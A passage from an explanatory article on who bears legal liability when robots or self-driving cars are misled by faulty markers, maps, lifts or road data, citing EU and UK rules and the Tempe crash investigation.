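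California's 2028 rules for remote drivers apparently keep the companies' distinction between driving and advising, which Koopman thinks the companies overstate. The Austin agent's answer determined what the car did, even though she never touched the controls.

### When the marker, map or door is at fault

These laws mostly concern the robot and the people supervising it. If the fault lies in the surroundings instead, several organisations may each be responsible for a part.

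Suppose a hospital lift lets a kitchen robot into the operating theatres, delaying a patient's operation. If the lift's computer failed to apply its list of permissions, the lift manufacturer is probably at fault. If a member of staff entered the wrong permission, the hospital is responsible. If the robot sent the lift another robot's identity, the kitchen robot's maker has to explain why. The patient can't tell which of these happened.

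New EU rules on defective products should make such claims easier. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and cover software and the digital services a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The supplier of a robot's map could therefore be liable for a dangerous error in it. If a defective robot injures someone, its manufacturer can't pay less on the grounds that a third party contributed to the accident, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that party.

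Britain has a similar arrangement for authorised self-driving cars. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to prove whether the car, the map or a missing road sign caused the accident. The 2024 Act also lets ministers require local authorities to provide their traffic restrictions digitally, so a council that supplied the wrong speed limit might be held responsible.

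A robot's manufacturer shouldn't be able to blame every missing marker on someone else. Floor stickers wear off and mud covers signs, so a careful manufacturer would expect this and design the robot to slow down or stop when a marker is missing. The manufacturer has a stronger excuse if someone deliberately moved a marker or gave the robot a plausible but false map.

Surroundings can also mislead people. In Tempe, the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The NTSB did not count the pattern among the causes, and it could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

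Investigators could reconstruct the crash because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and which way Vasquez was looking. Unless a warehouse robot guided by floor stickers stores which markers it read and which version of the map it used, nobody may be able to prove afterwards that a sticker was missing.
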